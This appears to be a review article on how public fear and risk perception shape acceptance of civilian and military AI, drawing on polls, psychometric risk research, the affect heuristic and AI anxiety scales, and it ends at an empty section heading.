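# Public fear of technological change and its effect on acceptance of military and civilian AI

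## What is being studied and how it is measured

Public fear of technological change is unease about new machines and their effects on society. People have long feared lost jobs, accidents, surveillance and new weapons. Artificial intelligence (AI) adds the fear of losing control, meaning that people could no longer direct, correct or stop the systems they have built. Psychologists, political scientists and pollsters study how these fears arise, and whether they change what people will use themselves and what they will let others do. The question covers both civilian and military uses of AI, because armed forces are adopting it at the same time as hospitals, employers and government offices.

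Surveys reported in 2026 show that people do not always reject AI when they fear it. In September, 73 percent of American adults in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, a survey from July and August, found that 72 percent of adults had used at least one major AI tool and that 48 percent of daily users were worried about AI. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, a survey of nine countries, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) found that people who saw more risk in AI gave more support to its military use, although they had expected less.

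Some of this is a real puzzle about human behaviour, but some of it comes from treating several different measures as if they all measured fear.

### Fear, risk perception, trust, attitude and acceptance

*Fear of AI* (Cugurullo and Acheampong, 2023) describes fear as a basic emotion that arises when a person senses a threat of physical or psychological harm, and that normally pushes the person to fight the threat or avoid it. Risk perception is a person's own judgement of how dangerous something is, which may differ a good deal from expert estimates. A person can feel fear while judging the risk to be low, like a nervous passenger who knows that flying is safe. Survey questions often don't separate the two. A respondent who reports being "somewhat concerned" about human survival may be frightened, or may have calmly concluded that a small chance of disaster deserves attention.

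Zhang (2021), in *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, uses an account of trust from organisational research, in which people find someone trustworthy when they see ability, benevolence and integrity in them. Software can have ability, but benevolence and integrity fit more naturally with the company or agency behind it, so a question about trust in AI may partly measure opinion of Google or of the government. Researchers have not settled on a definition of trust. In 2021, Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux reviewed 83 empirical papers on trust in AI-assisted decisions and found many incomplete definitions and some papers with none.

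An attitude is a person's overall evaluation of a thing, favourable or unfavourable. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) divide attitudes into thinking, feeling and acting, and warn that none of these translates directly into the others. They also drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI from 2014 to 2023, the vast majority of which concern thinking. Much of the evidence cited about fear of AI therefore concerns people's beliefs that AI will do harm, not how afraid they feel.

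Acceptance means willingness to use a technology or approval of its use by others. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a University of Manchester review of 251 studies, defines it more narrowly as willingness to use AI. That definition suits chatbots and cars, but hardly any respondent will ever operate a weapon, so acceptance of weapons can only mean approval. The two kinds of acceptance also affect respondents differently. Someone who uses a chatbot gets the benefit and can stop at any time, while someone who approves of targeting software will probably never see it at work.

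The same person can score differently on measures of fear, trust and acceptance. In 2018 Cugurullo and Acheampong asked 1,233 people in Dublin how worried they were about crashes, hacking and system failure in cars that AI drives with no human control, and whether they would use such a car as soon as it became available. Most were worried, yet the most common answer to the second question was "probably yes". A commuter who gave both answers would score high on fear and acceptance, and she might well score low on trust if asked whether the software can cope with a street full of cyclists. She may also expect the car to rid her of the stress of driving, and weigh that benefit against her worries.

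A well-made questionnaire measures concern, trust, use and approval separately. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March survey with the same title as the September one, has separate questions on how concerned people are about AI, how often they think they can trust the information it generates, and what they have used it for. Two more questions measure whether people support or oppose the military using AI to select targets and using it in surveillance.

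### The uses at issue

The main civilian uses of AI in this literature are health care (software that reads scans or advises on treatment), driving, hiring, and public services, where AI may answer citizens' questions or help decide what they receive. Unlike passengers who choose to ride in a self-driving car, job applicants do not choose to have a program sort their CVs, and they may not know that the program exists.

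Zhang argues that researchers should ask about particular uses like these, because respondents picture different things when asked about "AI" in general. In a 2018 American survey that she describes, most people assumed that Google Search, Google Translate and Netflix recommendations did not use AI, and they were more likely to think that virtual assistants and social robots did. Someone who told a pollster in those years that AI was frightening may have been picturing a humanoid robot, and may have regularly used AI without realizing it.

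Military AI is AI that armed forces use for any purpose. Jungherr and colleagues include logistics and back-office work, intelligence and surveillance, support for commanders' decisions, cyber and electronic warfare, targeting, and autonomous lethal systems. They classify these uses by how directly the system takes part in lethal force and how much authority to decide people give it. A program that schedules truck repairs is low on both measures. Software that proposes targets to an officer, who can refuse them, is close to lethal force but leaves the decision with a person. An autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack, is high on both. Their questionnaire has six scenarios, three lethal and three non-lethal, in which the AI advises, acts with a human in the loop, or acts alone.

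Human control is hard to describe in a survey question. It means that a person can actually understand what a system does, approve it, stop it and answer for the result. An officer who has a few seconds to confirm each of a hundred recommendations has a formal role but little control. A respondent who reads that "a human approves each strike" will probably picture a more careful review, and so may approve of an arrangement that differs from the one in use.

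### Polls and the margin of error

An opinion poll puts the same questions to a sample of people in order to estimate what share of a whole population would give each answer. Quinnipiac's interviewers reach their sample by dialling random landline and mobile numbers. Random selection is what allows a pollster to state a margin of error, the range within which the result would normally vary by the luck of the draw alone. For a simple random sample of *n* people, and a share *p* who give some answer, the usual 95 percent margin is

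1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The March poll had 1,397 respondents. With *p* at 0.5, where the margin is widest, the formula gives 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points. Quinnipiac published 3.3 points because it included the design effect, which accounts for the precision a sample loses, through weighting for example, compared with a simple random sample. If half the sample gave some answer, the share among all adults would plausibly lie between 46.7 and 53.3 percent. Estimates for subgroups are less certain, and the margin for the 800 employed adults in the same poll was 4.3 points. Estimates of change over time are also less certain, because the margins of two polls of this size combine to √(3.3² + 3.3²), or about 4.7 points. A rise of four points from one poll to the next could therefore be chance.

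The margin of error does not account for bad wording, the order of the questions, or people who never pick up the phone. It also assumes random selection. Rutgers surveyed 5,154 people, nearly four times as many as Quinnipiac did in March, but through an online research company that filled quotas for age, gender, race, ethnicity and region. The sample was then weighted to bring it closer to the American population. This method is reasonable, but the formula above has no firm basis for such a sample, and the larger number of respondents does not by itself make the result more exact. The Dublin survey's sample is less representative. People aged 18 to 24 made up 44 percent of its respondents but 13 percent of the city's population in the census, partly because much of the recruitment ran online and through universities. Cugurullo and Acheampong reply that worries differed little between age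 groups. This addresses the age imbalance, but people who fill in a questionnaire about driverless cars may also be unusually interested in them.

### Scales and the regression coefficient

A psychological scale measures a construct, which is something that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or trust. The researcher asks people to rate their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5, such as "I feel uneasy when a computer makes decisions about me", and averages the answers. Using several statements means that an unusual reading of one affects the score less. The researcher can also check whether people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the rest, and whether the score correlates with the things it should. Dreksler and colleagues complain that studies of AI opinion use measures that have passed such checks too little.

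Scales are useful for comparing people and for relating one construct to another, but they are a poor way to estimate how many people are anxious. An average of 3.4 out of 5 on an anxiety scale does not mean that most people are anxious, because the average depends on how strongly the researcher worded the statements.

To relate one score to another, researchers mostly use regression, which fits an equation to the answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that willingness to ride in a driverless car runs from 0 to 10, that expected benefit and worry each run from 1 to 5, and that the best-fitting equation is

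willingness = 3 + 1.0 × benefit − 0.5 × worry

The regression coefficient of worry is −0.5, which means that willingness is expected to fall by half a point when worry rises by one point and benefit stays the same. A woman with benefit 4 and worry 2 has a predicted willingness of 6. If her worry rose to 3, the prediction would drop to 5.5. A man with benefit 2 and worry 4 has a predicted willingness of 3, three points below her original 6. According to the equation, his greater worry accounts for one point of that gap and his lower expected benefit accounts for the other two.

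Jungherr and colleagues found a surprising positive association between perceived risk and support for military AI, in models that also include other factors, such as how much benefit people see in AI. A coefficient in such a model does not establish causation. With self-driving cars, for example, worry may make people less willing to use one, or people who dislike the idea may look for reasons to worry, and the same model would fit either case.

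### Survey experiments and focus groups

A survey experiment can separate those explanations, at least for whatever the researcher can vary. Respondents get different versions of a text at random, so the groups are alike on average in age, politics and prior fear, and any difference in their answers beyond chance comes from the text. Biały and colleagues describe a 2015 American experiment on autonomous weapons. In one version the weapons protected US soldiers and worked better than the alternatives; in another they were offensive and no more effective. The gap in support between the versions measures the effect of the description. However, the method records only a reaction to a few sentences, minutes after reading them. It doesn't show whether the effect would last a month, or persist after an argument with a neighbour or news of an accident.

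In a focus group, a moderator leads a few people through a discussion and the researcher looks for themes. Hadlington and colleagues used this method in Britain in 2022 to explore views of AI in defence. Their participants accepted AI in logistics but objected to it in lethal decisions, and they distinguished trust in the machine from trust in the organisation that runs it. They also believed that military use of AI was already widespread, an assumption a pollster might not have thought to ask about. Focus groups are most useful for finding out what a poll should ask. They are too small to show how common a view is, and one confident speaker can sway the others.

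### What researchers have covered so far

Biały and colleagues give a fair picture of how often researchers have used each tool and on what subjects. They searched Google Scholar and Crossref in January 2025, found more than 1,000 items, and cut them to about 150 by scoring the words in their titles and abstracts for relevance. They then followed up the references in those items, which brought the total to 251. The items were published between 2011 and 2025, more than half of them in 2023 or 2024, and include opinion polls and industry reports as well as academic papers.

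Nearly 60 percent of the items are surveys, and 12.4 percent, or about 31 studies, are survey experiments. There is therefore much more evidence on what people say about AI than on what would change their minds. The largest group by subject, 99 items, deals with AI in general, the kind of question that Zhang considers misleading. Security accounts for 29 items, or 11.5 percent, slightly more than health care with 26. But the security category includes police surveillance, the courts and disaster management as well as military AI, so the military share is below 11.5 percent. The United States alone is the subject of 28.3 percent of the items, and South America and Africa hardly appear.

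The review has gaps that bear directly on fear. Its search terms combined AI with "public perception", "public opinions", "public attitudes" and "trust", but did not include fear, anxiety or weapon. A study that used only those missing words could enter the collection only through another paper's references. Biały and colleagues read only work in English. They describe patterns across studies and do not pool the results into an average effect, which would hardly be possible because the studies define trust and acceptance in so many ways. Their funding came through GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, on terms that required a check of the paper for secret or sensitive material. They did not search systematically for studies of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, the hypothetical systems that would match or exceed people at most mental work and that are central to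 most arguments about human extinction. They noted with some surprise that general intelligence was almost absent from the empirical studies they had.

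## How people judge the risk of a new technology

Psychologists have studied risk perception since the 1970s, and two of their ideas help explain fear of new technology. The first is that people respond to a hazard's qualities, such as how catastrophic or unfamiliar it seems, as well as to the number of people it kills. The second is that an overall good or bad feeling about a technology shapes what people believe about both its risks and its benefits. Researchers developed both ideas by studying older hazards, often nuclear power, so how well they apply to AI is a separate question.

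### Dread and unfamiliarity

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands to judge 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013. They kept the original wording as far as they could, so their questionnaire is a good guide to the method, which psychologists call the psychometric approach.

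Some participants judged the risk of dying from each item, and others judged its benefit to society. Each group had to ignore what the other was judging. Those judging risk gave the least risky item a score of 10, an item that seemed twice as risky 20, and so on. Everyone then decided whether each item's present risk was too high, acceptable, or low enough that it could rise. According to the instructions, an unacceptably high risk called for "serious action, such as legislation to restrict its practice", so an answer of "too risky" was also a demand for regulation or something like it.

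Finally, participants rated every item on nine seven-point scales. Five scales covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon death or injury follows, how well the people exposed know the risk, how well scientists know it, and whether a person can avoid harm through skill or care. The other four covered how new the risk is, whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

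The averages make a table of 30 hazards by nine qualities, and many of the columns rise and fall together. Hazards that people face voluntarily, for example, tend to be ones that they also consider well known and controllable. Factor analysis is a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions that could produce such correlations. With two dimensions, and with each column rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the model is

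rating(*h*, *q*) ≈ *a*(*q*) × *D*(*h*) + *b*(*q*) × *U*(*h*)

Here *D*(*h*) and *U*(*h*) are the scores of hazard *h* on the two dimensions, and the loadings *a*(*q*) and *b*(*q*) measure how strongly quality *q* is linked to each dimension. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the quality of killing many people at once has loadings of 0.9 and 0.1. A hazard that scores 2 on the first dimension and 1 on the second should then be rated 1.9 standard deviations above average on that quality. Researchers use a computer to find the scores and loadings that reproduce the whole table most closely. They then rotate the axes so that each quality loads mainly on one dimension. Once they see which qualities belong to each dimension, they name it.

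Fischhoff and colleagues named their two dimensions dread risk and unknown risk. Dread covered hazards that seemed catastrophic, certain to kill and frightening at a gut level. Unknown risk, or unfamiliarity, covered risks that were new, delayed, involuntary and poorly understood by scientists or by the people exposed. A researcher can use the two scores to plot all 30 hazards on a map and compare their positions with the answers on acceptable risk. Dread matters more than unfamiliarity for those answers. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, sum up the early research by calling feelings of dread a major determinant of which risks the public accepts. Slovic (1987), in *Perception of risk*, concluded that regulators may write well-intended but ineffective policies if they do not understand how people respond to risk.

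Fox-Glassman and Weber found almost the same ranking of hazards by risk in the 2013 ratings as in the old ones, and two dimensions again accounted for it. But dread had become more influential, and involuntary exposure and lack of control now contributed more to it.

### Nuclear power as a rated hazard

Early researchers were especially interested in nuclear power because lay people and experts disagreed so much about it. *Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) compared how four groups ranked the risk of 30 items: members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a community group called the Active Club, and experts on risk. The League members and the students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item. The Active Club ranked it eighth, and the experts judged it much less risky than the League members and students did.

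To check whether overestimates of the number of deaths explained the lay ratings, Slovic and colleagues collected technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the items. The experts' risk ratings followed these estimates so closely that the experts seem to have taken "risk" to mean annual deaths. The lay ratings followed the estimates only moderately.

Lay people were thinking partly about the worst year when they judged risk. Slovic and colleagues asked them how many deaths to expect in an average year, and by how much to multiply that number if the year were disastrous. For nuclear power, almost 40 percent of respondents' answers implied more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter implied at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, the technical assessment used for comparison, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had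 about a 1 in 2,000,000 chance of happening in a given year with 100 reactors running. Multiplying the deaths by the probability gives 0.00165 expected deaths a year, so an accident that would kill thousands adds almost nothing to the annual average. The comparison is a little unfair to the public, because prompt deaths exclude people who die of cancer years later.

The qualities people saw in nuclear power help explain why they judged it so risky. It scored at or near the bad end of every scale: people saw its risks as involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but respondents considered them more voluntary, more familiar and less dreadful, and rated them less risky. Across all 30 items, Slovic and colleagues could predict the risk judgements of League members and students almost perfectly from four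 things: dread, the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal, and the respondents' own estimates of deaths in a normal and in a disastrous year. The experts' judgements were unrelated to any of the nine qualities. Because these predictions concern group averages, they explain why the typical League member feared nuclear power more than X-rays, but not why some members feared it more than others.

In Fox-Glassman and Weber's replication, nuclear power had an average risk score of 64, second only to handguns at 77. Motor vehicles scored 50, although they kill and injure far more people. Nuclear power's average benefit score was 58, the ninth highest of the 30 items. The risk and benefit scores cannot be subtracted from each other because each scale starts from its own lowest-rated item, but the ranks show that people can regard a technology as both very dangerous and very useful.

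### Control and involuntary exposure

*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), a study from the University at Buffalo, casts doubt on whether two dimensions are enough. It reports separate factor analyses of American views of four subjects: COVID-19, mpox, and the vaccines against each. Catastrophic impact, fatal consequences and the feeling of dread always belonged to the dread dimension, while lack of knowledge among the public and among scientists always belonged to the unknown dimension. But for two of the four subjects, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third dimension.

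This does not refute the older map, because the two analyses use different kinds of variation. Fischhoff and colleagues looked at how average ratings varied across 30 hazards, while an analysis of a single hazard can only use differences between respondents. Qualities that are correlated when people compare handguns with vaccines may not be correlated when they all rate one vaccine. Even so, involuntary exposure has not belonged consistently to either dimension. It was part of unfamiliarity in 1978 and contributed strongly to dread in 2013.

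Whether people accept a risk voluntarily matters a good deal for AI, because some uses, such as sorting CVs, are involuntary. A job applicant does not expect the sorting program to kill anyone and may know well how such programs work, so she would rate it low on dread and unfamiliarity. She objects because she never agreed to it and can do nothing about the result. A questionnaire that covered only the two classic dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, would not measure this objection.

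On the 1978 scale, "control" means the exposed person's ability to avoid death or serious injury through skill or diligence. Loss of control over AI is a different problem, in which a company can no longer direct its machines. A passenger in a driverless car can do very little to avoid a crash, even if the manufacturer can halt the whole fleet within minutes. A single question about control would mix up these two problems, which call for different remedies.

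### The affect heuristic

The psychometric approach describes hazards one quality at a time. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people often use the affect heuristic, a mental short cut in which they judge both the risk and the benefit of a technology from their overall feeling that it is good or bad. Someone who dislikes mobile phones, for example, will judge them both useless and dangerous.

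Finucane and colleagues wanted to explain why, in many studies, people who saw a high benefit in something also saw a low risk. If actual risks and benefits are related at all, they should rise together, because society tends to ban activities that are dangerous and bring little benefit. People would produce the inverse link if they judged both risk and benefit from the same feeling. They would also produce it through a more deliberate process, if they subtracted benefits from risks and reported the net result even when asked only about risk.

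To distinguish between the two explanations, the researchers put people under time pressure, which leaves less room for deliberate weighing. They asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risk and benefit of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants. About half had unlimited time, while the rest had 5.2 seconds per item, with a countdown on the screen. Time pressure should weaken the inverse link if people were carefully subtracting, and strengthen it if they were relying on feeling.

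The inverse link between judged risk and benefit was stronger under time pressure. The researchers calculated a correlation for each item across participants, on a scale from −1 (a perfect inverse link) to +1. The average was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. Thirteen of the 23 correlations were significantly negative under pressure, compared with two without it. For nuclear power plants, the figures were −0.30 and −0.07. The evidence is weaker when the correlation is calculated within each person across items. The averages were then −0.45 and −0.33, and the difference was at the edge of statistical significance. Each group had fewer than 30 students, so the experiment supports the idea but does not settle it.

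The inverse link between perceived risk and benefit is also less universal than this literature can suggest. Fox-Glassman and Weber had different people judge risk and benefit, and the correlation between their published average ratings across the 30 items is only about 0.06. Smoking and vaccinations fit the inverse pattern well, but surgery, police work and nuclear power score high on both, and food colouring scores low on both. The choice of items may partly explain the weak correlation. Another possible reason is that the link arises when one person judges risk and benefit in a row and the same feeling shapes both answers.

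In a second experiment, Finucane and colleagues told people about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology and tested whether this changed their judgement of the other. Efendic and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants first rated the risk and benefit of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10. They then read texts describing high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits, depending on their group, and rated everything again. The low-benefit text on natural gas, for instance, explained that gas cannot replace electricity for lighting or running motors, but did not mention danger.

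People who read about high risks lowered their estimate of the benefits, and people who read about high benefits lowered their estimate of the risks, which supported the main result. One prediction failed, because reading about low benefits did not raise people's estimate of the risks.

The affect heuristic offers a simple explanation of why news about a technology's benefits can lower its judged risk. People who learn that a technology is useful feel better about it, and because of that feeling they rate it as less dangerous, even though they have learned nothing about its safety. They could also reach the lower rating by reasoning, for example by assuming that engineers take more care with a technology on which many people depend. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither their experiment nor the original shows that feeling connects the two judgements. Their result does establish that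 the judgements influence each other, so a low risk rating may reflect either confidence in safety measures or effective advertising of the technology's benefits.

### How people weigh the risks and benefits of AI

The broadest test of these ideas on AI is a German survey by Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), *Mapping public perception of artificial intelligence*. It asked 1,100 people about 71 short statements on what AI might do within ten years. Some statements describe applications, such as driving cars, diagnosing illness, making art, hiring staff and determining warfare. Others describe consequences, such as the loss of many jobs or the destruction of humanity. Each respondent rated a random 15 statements, so about 230 people rated each statement.

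For every statement, respondents marked how likely it was to come true, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative they found it overall. The researchers call this last rating value. It measures approval, not willingness to use. The researchers converted all ratings to a scale from −100 to +100, on which 0 is neutral. The preprint, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), contains the averages for all 71 statements, including these:

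| In ten years, AI … | Risk | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| improves our health | 5.2 | 31.1 | 23.8 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 20.9 | 32.3 | 16.0 |
| independently drives automobiles | 36.1 | 22.3 | 3.6 |
| creates valuable works of art that people trade for money | −11.2 | −37.6 | −16.0 |
| destroys many jobs | 48.7 | −13.6 | −33.5 |
| destroys humanity | 42.3 | −29.4 | −43.4 |
| decides on hiring, promotions and terminations | 58.0 | −29.7 | −45.5 |
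| is beyond human control | 57.2 | −23.8 | −45.8 |
| determines warfare | 66.4 | −23.0 | −50.6 |

Only 16 of the 71 statements had a positive average value. The overall averages were 34.7 for risk, −5.2 for benefit and −19.7 for value, but these depend heavily on which statements the researchers chose. A list with fewer statements about crime and more about medicine would have produced more favorable averages. Comparisons between statements are more informative. Respondents rated AI that makes hiring decisions as a higher personal risk than AI that destroys humanity. They did not expect AI to destroy humanity, and some may have rated the risk low for that reason, as an expert would. In general, though, respondents' ratings of how likely a statement was had no significant relation to their ratings of its risk, benefit or value.

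Brauner and colleagues then used regression to predict the average value of each statement from its average risk and benefit. With the ratings written as fractions, so that 36.1 becomes 0.361, their equation is

value = 0.012 − 0.490 × risk + 0.672 × benefit + 0.138 × risk × benefit

The last term allows the effect of risk to depend on benefit, but its coefficient does not differ significantly from zero. Setting that small term aside, ten extra points of risk lower the expected value by about 4.9 points, and ten extra points of benefit raise it by about 6.7.

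Driverless cars are a fairly risky use with a high benefit. Their risk is close to the average for the list but well above neutral, and only seven statements have a higher benefit. The prediction for them is

0.012 − 0.490 × 0.361 + 0.672 × 0.223 + 0.138 × 0.361 × 0.223 = −0.004

or −0.4 on the original scale, almost exactly neutral. AI art is a use with low risk and low benefit. Its prediction is

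0.012 − 0.490 × (−0.112) + 0.672 × (−0.376) + 0.138 × (−0.112) × (−0.376) = −0.180

or −18.0. The actual averages were 3.6 and −16.0, so the equation does well in both cases. People saw far more danger in a car that drives itself than in a computer that paints, and they still preferred the car, because they could see a use for it.

The equation accounts for 96.5 percent of the variance in value across 71 averages. Averaging over some 230 people removes most of the disagreement between them, so nobody could predict an individual German's opinion of AI art this well. The questions also overlap in meaning. A respondent who has just marked a use as "useful" is likely to mark it as "positive" too, and the correlation between average benefit and average value was 0.90. Some of benefit's apparent power to predict value may come from this overlap.

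In Dolan's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* (2025), Philipp Brauner, the study's lead author, concludes that showing people tangible benefits may make AI more acceptable than trying to reduce its risks would. He calls this finding controversial, and the survey alone cannot confirm it. People's judgements of risk and benefit may shape their overall judgement of AI, as the advice assumes, or an overall feeling about AI may shape all three judgements, as the affect heuristic implies. An experiment like that of Efendic and colleagues, but with texts about AI instead of natural gas, would test the advice better.

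The inverse link between perceived risk and benefit appears in the German data, with a correlation of −0.52 across the 71 statements. Much of this can be explained by the content of the statements, since any reader would judge "AI is misused by criminals" more dangerous and less useful than "AI improves our health". Across respondents the correlation was −0.64, so people who gave higher risk ratings on average tended to give lower benefit ratings. This is closer to what the affect heuristic predicts, although respondents who happened to draw the more alarming statements would show the same pattern. Approval does not always fall as perceived risk rises, however. Jungherr and colleagues found a positive association between perceived risk and support for military AI.

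Older respondents saw somewhat more risk, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI and able to handle it saw somewhat less. Together with gender and general readiness to use technology, these traits explained only about 6 percent of the differences in perceived risk. Respondents agreed more on what governments should do. Asked to choose one priority for governing AI, 45.3 percent picked human control and supervision, while 13.0 percent picked transparency, the next most common choice. This preference is another reason to measure control separately from dread.

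Brauner and colleagues' map shows risk against benefit rather than dread against unfamiliarity, because they did not use the nine scales of the psychometric approach. Tanibe (谷辺, 2026) provides some evidence on unfamiliarity in *人工知能の開発・利用に関するリスク認知調査*, a Japanese survey of 1,000 online panel members conducted in December 2024. Of these, 46.0 percent saw more good than bad in AI and 16.2 percent saw more bad than good. On average, they rated AI more favourably than nuclear power or genetically modified crops. When Tanibe asked about six possible risks from the spread of AI, the most common worry was that AI would bring risks nobody had foreseen, which 65.8 percent expected. Fewer expected concrete risks such as unemployment.

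Tanibe interprets this as an effect of unfamiliarity, arguing that AI is changing so fast that people worry less about any particular harm than about not knowing what will come. This is plausible, but it rests on a single statement that is easy to agree with, and without ratings of dread or a factor analysis, we can't tell where AI would fall relative to nuclear power on the earlier map of risks. People who felt that AI was close to their everyday lives were less inclined to expect unforeseen risks, as the theory would suggest, but people who knew more science were more inclined to expect them. Tanibe suggests that the latter group follows news about AI more closely and has learned from it how hard the technology is to predict. If so, "unfamiliar" covers both feeling that AI is remote and knowing that it is hard to predict, and explaining AI to people may reduce the first while increasing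 the second.

The same survey contains a hint of the affect heuristic. People who believed that AI judges more ethically than humans do also thought it less serious if hackers stole data that companies had collected to train AI. Tanibe concludes that these people's generally favourable image of AI had influenced how they judged a largely unrelated risk.

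## Anxiety about rapid technological change

Many of the Japanese respondents in Tanibe's survey expected AI to bring unforeseen risks. People may have this kind of worry without a particular hazard in mind, simply because too much is changing at once. The American writer Alvin Toffler made this idea famous in his book *Future Shock* (1970). He compared future shock to culture shock, the disorientation travellers feel abroad, except that it affects people at home when their own society changes too fast for them to adjust.

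Toffler did not provide a way to measure future shock. In the 1980s, as computers reached offices and classrooms, psychologists developed measures of a narrower condition, computer anxiety. Brenda Loyd and Clarice Gressard included an anxiety subscale in their Computer Attitude Scale (1984), and Robert Heinssen, Carol Glass and Luanne Knight followed with the Computer Anxiety Rating Scale (1987). One of its 19 statements is about the fear of destroying a lot of information by hitting the wrong key. AI anxiety scales cover a wider range of fears because AI can affect people who never use it. Technological anxiety, in this wider sense, is lasting unease about using new technology, being affected by it or being replaced by it.

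### Why panics recur

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who concluded in 1941 that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema. The number of radios Americans owned had grown from 6,000 in 1922 to 44 million by 1940. Parents and doctors later had much the same worries about comic books, television, video games and social media.

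Orben describes a cycle with four stages. First, the public becomes worried about a new technology, partly because of technological determinism, the belief that technology drives social change and that society can do little to steer it. Second, politicians take up the worry, which makes them look protective, and ask scientists for answers. Third, the scientists start almost from scratch because they have no theory that carries over from older technologies. They ask whether television or the smartphone harms children in general, and only later find that it depends on the child and on what the child is watching. Fourth, before they have useful evidence, a newer technology arrives and the public starts worrying about that instead.

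Some people use this history to play down present fears. ITIF, an American think tank, blames such beliefs on "generations of fear mongers" in the blurb for its podcast *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020). *Avoiding Irrelevance*, a preprint on technophobia among psychologists, makes the stronger claim that early concerns have repeatedly proved exaggerated, and then wrong, once most people used a technology.

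A fear of new technology can be justified even though such fears recur. In Orben's account, a panic ends because people find something newer to worry about, so its end is not evidence that they were mistaken. People also tend to call a fear a panic only if it came to nothing, so histories of technology panics seldom mention the doctors who correctly warned in the 1920s against adding lead to petrol. Most of Orben's examples are also media that children use for fun, which makes them a poor guide to software that sorts job applicants or proposes military targets. Orben herself thinks someone will eventually invent a seriously harmful technology, and she wants faster research so that governments can act before it is too entrenched to change.

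### How researchers measure AI anxiety

Wang and Wang introduced the widely used AI Anxiety Scale in *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence anxiety scale* (2022) because they thought existing questionnaires were of limited use for AI. The scale has 21 statements in four subscales. The learning subscale covers anxiety about learning how AI works or how to use it, and the job replacement subscale covers fear that AI will take over people's work. The AI configuration subscale covers fear of humanlike machines, and the sociotechnical blindness subscale covers fears that AI will malfunction, get out of control or be misused. The term "sociotechnical blindness" comes from an earlier argument that people fear runaway AI because they overlook the humans who design and operate it.

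A scale is reliable if its statements give consistent results. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which in its standardised form is

α = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

where *k* is the number of statements and *r* is the average correlation between pairs of them. Alpha rises when the statements agree more closely, and also when there are simply more of them. An Indian study that used Wang and Wang's scale, *Development and Validation of the Scale for Artificial Intelligence Anxiety* (2026), gives its alpha as 0.964. With 21 statements, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56. The scores are therefore consistent, but alpha cannot show whether they measure anxiety or something else.

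Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, combined statements from this scale and several others into a 63-item questionnaire. Between July and October 2024, 1,151 adults in Türkiye rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers found nine dimensions in a factor analysis of a random 70 percent of the answers and confirmed that the same nine fitted the remaining 30 percent well.

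| Dimension | Sample statement | Alpha | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI anxiety | "I feel uneasy about the increasing role of AI in daily life." | 0.93 | 3.70 |
| Sociotechnical blindness | "People often overlook the societal consequences of AI." | 0.95 | 3.41 |
| Technoparanoia | "AI is being secretly used to monitor society." | 0.90 | 3.39 |
| Fear of machine revolt | "AI may one day act against human control." | 0.96 | 3.03 |
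| Job replacement anxiety | "AI technologies will lead to widespread job losses." | 0.81 | 2.88 |
| Technophobia | "I avoid new technologies whenever possible." | 0.87 | 2.86 |
| Interaction anxiety | "I feel uncomfortable interacting with AI agents." | 0.95 | 2.79 |
| Technology self-efficacy | "I am confident in using technology to solve problems." | 0.90 | 3.39 |
| Learning orientation | "I am willing to learn more about AI technologies." | 0.91 | 4.03 |

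Self-efficacy (confidence in one's own ability) and willingness to learn are not anxieties. Several of the other statements, such as those about job losses and machine revolt, express beliefs rather than feelings, as do most survey questions on AI. "Sociotechnical blindness" has also changed meaning. In Uğur and Dursun's version, a high scorer thinks society is neglecting the risks of AI, which is closer to a political complaint than a fear.

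The machine revolt dimension has the highest alpha in the table but only three statements. By the formula above, their average correlation must be about 0.88, so they are probably near-paraphrases of one another. They measure one belief very consistently but would miss someone who expects people to hand over control gradually, without a revolt.

The number of anxieties that researchers find also depends on what they ask about. *Dimensions of artificial intelligence anxiety based on the integrated fear acquisition theory*, a study from Beihang University in China, found eight factors using 494 valid questionnaires, compared with Wang and Wang's four and Uğur and Dursun's nine.

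### Who is anxious about what

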